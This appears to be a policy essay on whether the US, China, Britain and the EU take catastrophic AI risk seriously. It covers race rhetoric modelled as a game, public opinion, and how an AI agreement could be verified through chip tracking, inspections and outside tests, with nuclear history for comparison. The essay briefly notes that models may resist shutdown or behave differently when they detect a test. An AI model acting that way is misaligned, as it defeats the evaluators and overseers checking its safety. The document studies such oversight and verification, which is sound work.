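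Avani Desai asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is a good question. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The accord would mean more if the government did something similar for AI, or fined companies that broke their promises. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

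Trump also gave up very little in the accord. The companies will pay the auditors, and he can claim credit for safety without admitting that AI might escape control. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which fits the US government's tendency to treat AI as a security problem.

### American testing and American law

Companies can also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, but no federal law requires them to. Biden's legal requirement that they report safety tests lasted less than 15 months. The centre's tests are better evidence of official concern than any speech, because the centre has continued to study cyberattacks and weapons under two presidents with opposite attitudes to AI safety.

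In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones. It also tested how often they repeated the Chinese government's political claims. The security findings may be sound, but Washington gives up nothing by publishing a rival's faults. An equally frank government report on a popular American model would be better evidence of Washington's priorities.

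Congress has passed binding rules on AI when the harm was easier to picture. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Federal law has no comparable requirement to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or resist shutdown. The United States and China use content laws to protect very different things, but both have stronger laws on what AI may show people than on catastrophic risks.

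California has gone further than Congress. A state law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Mills, which is a small sum for companies this size. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

American companies have sacrificed more than their government to show that they take the risks seriously. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Liu. Ma Jihua, one of the experts Global Times consulted in September, had predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic's delay gives competitors time to catch up, which a company using safety only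 as advertising would try to avoid. However, two months is short, and a company about to sell shares to the public may want to look responsible.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has spent money on AI risk but has not passed a law to address it. Its government started what became the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and the institute has continued through two changes of prime minister. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea. More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill, so the institute needs companies' permission to test their models.

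The EU comes closest to passing all four tests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. These powers apply to the French company Mistral as well as to American and Chinese firms. Lawmakers kept them even when pressure led them to delay the rules on high-risk uses, which Mills reports will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. But the burden on Europe is lighter than it would be on the United States or China, because most of the companies that have to obey are foreign. The Commission would send its strongest signal by withdrawing a model that European businesses relied on.

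| | Costly? | Specific? | Same at home and abroad? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes for censorship, little so far for catastrophe | In guidance, not in binding rules | Names the same dangers, but stresses safety more to foreigners | AI law dropped in 2025 and promised again in 2026 |
| United States | Little; companies bear the cost of the accord | Clear dates, undefined standards | Rejects global controls everywhere, but Trump and his agencies disagree about the danger | Testing survived a new president; compulsory reporting did not |
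| Britain | Pays for testing, imposes no duties | In the institute's research more than in the Manchester Compact | Asks others for principles it has not made law | Institute yes, promised bill no |
| EU | Yes, though mostly for foreign companies | Yes | Yes | Yes for systemic risk, delayed for high-risk uses |

### What secrecy hides

This table relies on public evidence, so it may miss some of what governments are doing. Chinese companies could have tested hundreds of models privately. American intelligence agencies could have persuaded a company to hold back a model for reasons neither will discuss. Publishing a full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would also be dangerous, so a careful government might withhold it and seem to be ignoring the risk.

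There are signs of such hidden work in China. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, released tests of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's work has identified high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the reported results are anonymous. Officials may therefore know which company's model is most dangerous, though the public does not. The 3.6 percent figure measures how much Chinese companies publish, so it doesn't show that they rarely test.

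Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for missing laws, at least in the United States. A federal agency needs legal authority that a court can examine before it can force a company to submit to testing, and Congress would have had to pass that law in public. The absence of a published rule is weaker evidence in China, where regulators sometimes give companies unpublished instructions. But open model releases are public, so if the Chinese government has privately decided that some models are too dangerous to share, outsiders will eventually notice that companies have stopped sharing them.

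The judgement that neither government has given the other much reason for trust also still holds, because a sacrifice does not reassure a rival that cannot see it. Xi's warning to the Politburo about loss of control was good evidence of sincerity, but foreigners did not learn of it for months. Governments that want credit for private tests need to show somebody the results.

They could do this without publishing anything dangerous. Concordia AI's summary gives failure rates for DeepSeek's model but no instructions for causing harm. In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations to discuss what qualifications outside testers should have. If European regulators came to trust a tester based in Beijing, the tester could vouch for Chinese results that the companies did not want to release in full.

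## Does talk of an AI race make agreement harder?

Race talk doesn't rule out every agreement, since the United States and China announced their AI dialogue less than two weeks after Donald Trump posted about winning AI. But such talk may be one reason the two governments promised only to exchange views.

Talk of an AI race can change how much governments think winning is worth. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world permanently has more reason to cheat on an agreement than one that expects the winner to gain only a few years of higher exports. Such talk can also make governments trust each other less, since officials who keep hearing that a rival will do anything to win will doubt its promises.

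Talk of a race can also create pressure at home that limits what leaders can concede. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which turned out not to exist. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, still asked for 950 new missiles, reportedly because that was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered".

### A race in numbers

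A simple game shows how a government's choice depends on the value of winning and on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or race ahead with it. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
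| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. Each government does best if both restrain and worst if it restrains alone.

Suppose American officials think China will show restraint with probability p. If they show restraint too, they get 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so their expected payoff is 4p. If they race, they get 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so their expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be greater than 2/3. The same calculation applies to China.

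Two governments that would both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough in the other. If a year of hostile speeches lowered American confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, restraint would go from the better choice (3.2 against 2.8) to the worse one (2.4 against 2.6), even with no change in the technology.

Now suppose officials come to believe that the winner takes all, which raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint, worth 4p, would be the better choice only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Reassurance from Beijing would not help, because even officials who were certain that China would keep its word would get 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint.

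Only one government has to believe this for both to race. If Beijing still valued racing alone at 3 but knew that Washington valued it at 5, it would expect Washington to race. Beijing would then race too, to get 2 instead of 0.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the winner-takes-all belief the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons that can cheaply neutralise its opponents' defences, and could force everyone else to stop.

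Inspection changes the sums. Suppose inspectors catch a government that secretly races with probability d, after which both governments race and get 2 each. A government that restrains while the other cheats now gets 2d on average instead of 0. A cheat facing an honest rival gets 2d + 5(1 − d), or 5 − 3d. Restraint pays if

4p + 2d(1 − p) > (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p(1 + d) > 2(1 − d), or p > 2(1 − d)/(1 + d). If racing alone is worth only 3, the same steps give p > 2(1 − d)/(3 − d).

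| Chance of catching a breach (d) | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Inspectors who catch half of all breaches do just enough to cancel out the effect of the winner-takes-all belief. If they catch nine in ten, it hardly matters whether officials hold that belief. So in this game, talk of a race does the most damage to agreements that nobody can check.

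Fear of the technology itself can also make restraint the better choice. Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that the winner will control its AI. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters also expect rapid progress but think that humanity will probably lose control. Suppose there are no inspectors, and that any racing brings a chance q of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0. Racing is then worth (1 − q)(2 + 3p), and restraint is better if p > 2(1 − q)/(1 + 3q). If q is 0.5, restraint is better for a government that puts the chance of its rival also holding back above 0.4. If q is 0.2 or less, restraint is never better.

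This result is disturbing because it means officials would accept a one-in-five chance of disaster even if they fully trusted the other side. It depends on officials scoring a disaster as no worse than losing the race. A government that thought human extinction was much worse than Chinese or American dominance would stop at a lower risk, but one that called the danger a hoax would set q at zero and consider only the race.

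The game leaves out a lot. Its two players choose only once, while real governments can punish a breach later. If the game repeated indefinitely and each government responded to cheating by racing forever, restraint could survive even if racing alone were worth 5, as long as each government valued the next round at least a third as much as the current one. Winner-takes-all talk undermines that too, because a race that someone wins for good leaves no later round in which to punish cheating.

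The game also treats the countries as equals and leaves out the companies that build the systems. Its inspectors never raise false alarms, reveal secrets or arrive too late. Most importantly, it assumes that words change payoffs and expectations, which has to be tested against evidence.

### How common is race talk?

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for descriptions of AI as a contest, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then judged whether each writer was explaining the world, calling for change or criticising the idea of a race.

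The number of articles describing an AI race grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most writers used the race frame to explain rather than to call for change. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, while those from other countries came mostly from the French and Russian governments.

For a second study, CSET searched over seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. Newspapers and magazines for general readers had converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied in the frames they used. The researchers suggested that a hardening of specialist opinion between 2012 and 2015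 may have spread to the public, but the order of events is weak evidence that one caused the other.

They also found that more than 95 percent of the articles, many of them ordinary financial news, used none of the four frames. Race talk dominated the argument about what AI meant, but most articles about AI did not contain it. Both studies end before ChatGPT and the American chip controls of 2022. Neither measured how the coverage affected governments, so CSET's warning that the coverage could undermine cooperation on testing and safety was a prediction.

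Government strategies are better evidence of what officials think. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) reports the first results of a planned comparison of American, Chinese and European documents, covering 15 Chinese ones. These rarely named the United States or the EU. They presented AI mostly as an economic opportunity and a contest for markets, but they also linked it to national security and called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The researchers thought it conceivable but very unlikely that a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps frighten the other, would arise "almost entirely" from perceptions.

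Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and contrasts this with talk of winning or losing a war. Several countries can hold advantages at once, so Xi's phrase leaves more room for a deal than Trump's. A suspicious American could still read "take the lead" as a sign that China intends to get ahead of the United States.

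*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) found that American, Chinese and EU policy documents had more in common than most scholars had noticed. All three governments described AI as a useful tool with manageable risks, which the researchers saw as common ground. But this shared view is a weak basis for a treaty on catastrophic risks, because a government that thinks it can manage a risk by itself doesn't need promises from other governments. Schmid also worked on a 2025 study of the supposed arms race. According to a summary by her research group, PEASEC, the study found that opportunities for cooperation exist but "are rarely used".

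### Does race talk change people's minds?

In 2018 researchers at the University of Oxford ran an experiment with 2,000 Americans, which they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read nothing more. The others each read a short article:

- a call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, quoting a national security official
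- a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk
- the same warning, with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone

The Musk article reduced support for more spending on military AI by 27 percent. The other two articles had little effect on that question, and none of the three did much to change support for cooperating with China. Oddly, the Hawking article gave the same warning of war but did not have the same effect as the Musk article. Musk may have been more persuasive, or the result may be partly chance, since the researchers tested three articles on two questions.

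The comparison group had also heard that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how race talk affects people who haven't heard any. It suggests that another call to beat China has little further effect on people who have already heard such talk.

Most respondents also did not see a choice between competing and cooperating. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the correlation between the two answers as −0.05, which is close to zero. If respondents had thought that preparing for a race ruled out a deal, those who supported one policy would have tended to reject the other. Among Musk's readers the correlation was −0.12, still very weak.

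A much larger experiment tested support for AI rules rather than reactions to talk of a race. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international to national rules by about 3 percentage points, and this preference was clearer for AI in warfare.

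The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a safety agreement, were exceptions. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Race talk might explain this, but so might the two countries' leading position, because people in a leading country have less to gain from sharing authority. Lundgren and Tallberg favour the second explanation and point to similar patterns in trade and environmental politics. The proposals they showed respondents didn't specify whether a rival would comply, which is the expectation that matters in the game.

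Accusations of broken promises on trade lower trust between the United States and China, among people in both countries. Accusations about AI could have the same effect, though most people know more about tariffs and jobs than about AI laboratories.

American polls give some idea of how far talk of a race moves opinion. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, asked voters about AI policy before and after raising the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the threat rather than from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted.

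Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that, when made to choose, a majority of the voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

Other surveys seem to find the opposite. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House's description of a race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that a smaller share, 43 percent, considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. The results are compatible if people want both a lead and rules, as many of the Oxford respondents did.

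American leaders may therefore have more room for a deal than their speeches suggest. But the support that polls find for stricter rules in general could fall quickly once opponents of an actual agreement ran advertisements about Chinese cheating. Ordinary voters also don't negotiate agreements, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with degrees, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

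### What it costs to speak up

In some cases, race talk has made concessions harder. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the reaction when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill to call for more international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of an industry-funded campaign group said that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda effort.

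The pressure also affects people in China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, but it shows how the effect might work. A Chinese official who proposes a limit would have to explain why China should slow down while Americans say they are racing.

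Officials who describe AI as a race can still negotiate with their rivals. After the Sanders event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", yet within months he was negotiating the incident channel with China. Bessent was less open to political attack than Sanders, because few Republicans would accuse Trump's treasury secretary of being soft on China.

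### The case against race talk

Scholars have warned about this language for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that the race narrative, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They suggested describing AI in ways that foster collaboration. They also acknowledged that the narrative had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

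Eight years later, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued that a country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of what it builds. They don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, but they fear it may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. In the game, this would mean Beijing losing confidence in American restraint.

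They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. That probably makes words matter more. American intelligence eventually disproved the missile gap with satellite photographs, but no photograph shows how capable a model is, so officials have to rely more on what companies and governments say about it.

Slowing down could also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives is a major source of miscalculation, so faster development could make the world more stable. Her argument works only if the uncertainty ends once the technology arrives. If AI kept improving quickly after that, governments would still be unsure of each other's capabilities. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unbridled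 competition invites disaster.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that even if countries are competing, dropping safety rules would not help one of them win. Leads don't last. For example, the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty, while weaker safeguards would leave every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

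Abiri's first argument is the most useful for diplomacy, because a lead that lasts a few months isn't worth a 5. But although the gap has been shrinking so far, believers in the dominance doctrine expect that to change once AI can do AI research by itself. They think a lead of months might then be enough to dominate.

The claim about rules is harder to accept as Abiri states it. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but both also benefited from large government subsidies.

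Abiri also argues that the race story reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Many AI declarations are toothless, but so are many declarations on subjects that nobody describes as a race.

### Do interests come first?

The opposing view is that governments and companies talk about a race because they are in one, or because they benefit from saying they are. If that is right, asking them to use milder language would change little.

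According to oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, although other countries can manage with less advanced systems. On this view, the 5 in the game describes the world accurately, and politicians who talk of a race are only describing it too. But the institute also finds that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. If that continues, the country that gets there first would probably not gain a lasting advantage.

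Commercial interest explains a lot of American race talk. Transformer traces this talk from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Its account runs to 2024, when opponents of a Californian safety bill said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's Action Plan. Sacks said it was an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it.

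That remark supports both sides. Companies may well choose the language to serve their own interests, but they would not use it if it had no effect on lawmakers.

The history of chip policy is better evidence for the view that interests come first. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China and Trump's officials loosened some of those restrictions, both in the name of winning the race. The policy changed when people with different beliefs and business ties took office. Rendall and colleagues see the chip sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

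Cooperation has also continued despite talk of a race. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term, even as cooperation between the governments broke down. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers who look only at the rivalry overlook a growing number of forums where countries work on shared problems. But researchers give up much less than governments do when they cooperate, so their success is weak evidence that the US or Chinese government would accept limits.

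Evidence from the cold war is mixed. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. He took the phrase back only in 1988, after the deal, which suggests that leaders' rhetoric follows their interests. But he had already softened his tone in a televised speech in January 1984, more than a year before arms talks resumed.

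The two explanations can also reinforce each other. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the arms race frame "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A chip company might use race talk to win a subsidy, Beijing might respond by spending more, and the race would then be real enough to justify the next subsidy. Both governments would be acting on their interests, but the talk would have helped create those interests.

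### How to tell the difference

A better experiment would include a control group that reads nothing about a race. Researchers could give other participants the race description, then ask everyone whether they would support a particular agreement and how likely the rival would be to keep it. They could also vary how well inspectors could detect cheating. If the game's predictions are right, race talk should do the most harm when detection is weak and very little when it is strong. The experiment would need to include Chinese participants and, ideally, officials in both countries.

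Minutes of private meetings would help to show whether leaders believe what they say, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. Weaker evidence comes from Axios reporters, cited by Transformer, who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to beating China. This suggests that the officials believed what they said, though they may have adjusted it for the reporters.

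A quicker test is to look at timing. If words matter by themselves, policy should sometimes change after the language does, even when the balance of power and money stays the same. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some of them already describe AI differently from Trump. But they also have different donors and voters, so a change in policy would not prove that their language caused it.

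The timing of any Chinese move to centralise computing power may make it easier to separate China's response to American words from its response to American actions. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state-led race to artificial general intelligence would probably require. If Beijing began to do so after several speeches about American dominance, with no new chip controls, that would be good evidence that the talk was driving the race. If it did so only after Washington tightened chip controls, the controls would be the more likely cause.

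## Can an agreement be verified if states call inspection spying?

Inspectors who reliably catch cheating could make an AI agreement worth signing even for a government that expects the winner of a race to take everything. But a rival has to let them in, and governments have accused inspectors of spying since the first proposals to control nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Chinese government made a similar accusation about a computer chip.

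### What would inspectors check?

An AI inspector would mostly have to find out what computers had been doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a declaration in which a government lists its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

- Did the declared models and their outputs really come from the declared work?
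- Do the models have the properties claimed for them, such as a low score on a test of help with biological weapons?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing done at the known data centres?
- Is the government hiding other data centres?

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, it would build a secret data centre, and its rival could count on only a 30 percent chance of detecting the violation.

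Baker and colleagues cover only AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so their methods would mostly miss a small group misusing a finished model. They also do not settle which rules would make anyone safer. An inspector could confirm that a model passed a weapons test without knowing whether the test measured the real danger.

The American institute MIRI has published one of the most ambitious plans. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the plan depends heavily on verification, including tracking chips.

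### What each method would show a rival

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each eventually provide separate evidence. The table also includes location reports and outside tests, which come from other proposals.

| Method | How it works | What a rival could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports | A chip answers a coded message, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Roughly where the chip is | Shows nothing about its use |
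| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Potentially code, data and models | Both sides must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | A device records traffic between chips | How a company trains its models, and perhaps the models themselves if the device leaks | Needs new equipment that both sides have examined |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare electricity use with the declared work | How busy a data centre is, and when | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
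| Tests by outsiders | Evaluators try to get dangerous behaviour from a model | Its abilities and how to defeat its safeguards | The model may notice the test and behave differently |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Whatever those staff know | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | The same, including unrelated secrets | People can lie |
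| Intelligence agencies | Each country watches the other | Whatever its spies can get | Hard to show the evidence to anyone else |

Engineers are trying to reduce how much the technical verification methods reveal. A company declaring a training run would first give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its code and data, a short number that would change if anyone altered either. Taps would then record fingerprints of the traffic between the chips. Afterwards, inspectors would choose portions of the run at random, and a separate computer that both sides had examined would repeat them. The inspectors would need to see only whether the results matched.

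Sampling reduces the number of portions that must be repeated. If 5 percent of the portions were false, the chance that 60 random checks would miss all of them is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent. This assumes that a false portion always fails when repeated, but a clever cheat would try to make false portions pass.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that such tools might check, for instance that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones. The tools would keep model weights, customer data and test questions hidden. Amodo hopes to sell a solution, so its optimism needs checking. The startup Lucid Computing has allowed some outside checking of its own equipment by letting a government-funded team attack it and publish the failures.

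Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until research advances considerably, though interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many agreements is probably feasible even very soon, given enough political will and some participation by the countries being monitored. According to both analyses, developers could spread training over many sites. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would need regular revision.

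### How a location check became a "back door"

Checking the location of chips, the least intrusive method in the table, has already caused a diplomatic dispute. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to require that advanced American chips for export be able to confirm their location, so that smugglers getting them into China could be caught. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, also wanted chips that would not start without a proper licence. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern".

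Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a message within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by stealing the secret code that identifies it.

At the time, Nvidia was trying to restart Chinese sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration had blocked the sales in April and relented in mid-July. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July.

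In its explanation, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). Chinese officials thus drew their evidence from the American debate. The evidence was weak, because Congress would hardly have needed a law to add tracking to chips that already reported their position. But the regulator was right that some Americans wanted tracking, and Foster's version went further.

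Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or let anyone control them remotely. The next day, the People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company in a commentary entitled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, defends the summons as normal international practice.

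On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer replied by rejecting all back doors and kill switches, so the company was now disagreeing with American lawmakers as well as Chinese regulators. A week later Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were not part of the chips, but the report made Chinese suspicions look much more plausible. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

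Beijing probably had other motives besides fear of surveillance. The government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just talked about getting China "addicted" to American ones. The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door.

### Why the first use matters

A treaty limiting computing power would require knowing where the chips are, and location reports are an easy way to start. But American lawmakers first presented these reports as a way to keep chips out of China, and China's regulator has called them a security risk, so any Chinese negotiator who accepted them would have to explain why they were now acceptable.

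The proposed reports would also have come only from American chips and gone only to an American company or agency. Under a treaty, chips from both countries could send reports to both governments or to an organisation that the governments choose together.

The United States might find this just as hard to accept. Congress would have to let China attach a device to the computers that train America's best models. It has paid telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, for fear that Beijing could use it to spy.

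States would find verification equipment more frightening if it could also switch chips off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about using the same equipment for verification and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Negotiators could go further and keep shutdown functions out of the equipment. They would lose a way to stop violations quickly, but countries would be less afraid that a rival might turn off their hospitals' computers during a war.

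In January 2026 the US Commerce Department required H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and Fudan University says this heightened Chinese fears of tampering. Such fears have also spread to AI models. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, accused Anthropic's Claude of "covert monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

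Yet the "security proofs" that the People's Daily asked for were a form of verification. To provide them, Nvidia would have had to show that each chip contained only what its published design included. Baker and colleagues list almost the same problem among the research a treaty needs, because inspectors must compare a scan of a chip with its design before either side can trust the chip's records. American and Chinese engineers could work on this problem together without first agreeing whether Nvidia had done anything wrong.

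### When Moscow stopped calling inspectors spies

Nuclear history is one test of whether hostile words about inspection are a lasting obstacle to agreement. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities and send inspectors to look for secret ones. Under his plan, no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

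Soviet diplomats wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and they rejected inspectors with free access as a violation of sovereignty and a cover for espionage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, cites one author who concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other authors also blame secrecy, domestic politics and growing mistrust between the two powers.

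The espionage charge was partly true. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, and inspectors would have learned how far its scientists had got and where its factories were. That information would have helped American bomber crews in a war.

Soviet leaders continued to call inspection spying for decades. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this as spying. Eisenhower later said he had been sure the Soviets would refuse, so an offer of inspection can also be propaganda. But by late 1962 Khrushchev was willing to allow two or three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests. President Kennedy wanted at least seven, and in 1963 they settled for a partial ban without inspections.

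In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the dispute over inspections by agreeing to check their first limits on missiles with their own spy satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so the agreement allowed some spying as a means of verification.

On-site inspection became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In July 1986 Soviet scientists let American colleagues install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. That September Moscow accepted foreign inspection of large military exercises, and in 1987 it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors then lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah.

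Meanwhile, the United States turned out to be less willing to accept inspection than it had claimed. Early in 1987, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere. When the Soviets began to agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies worried that inspections would expose their own secrets, and the negotiators withdrew the demand.

This evidence suggests that Soviet interests and leaders changed before the charge of espionage lost its force. Gorbachev needed to reduce the cost of the arms race and thought secrecy was harming his country. Diplomats had not first persuaded the Soviet Union to drop the charge. Beijing's complaints about back doors therefore don't prove that China will never accept inspectors, but gentler language from Washington is unlikely to be enough to bring about inspections like those at Votkinsk. More than forty years passed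 between Baruch's speech and the treaty, and AI is developing too quickly for governments to wait that long.

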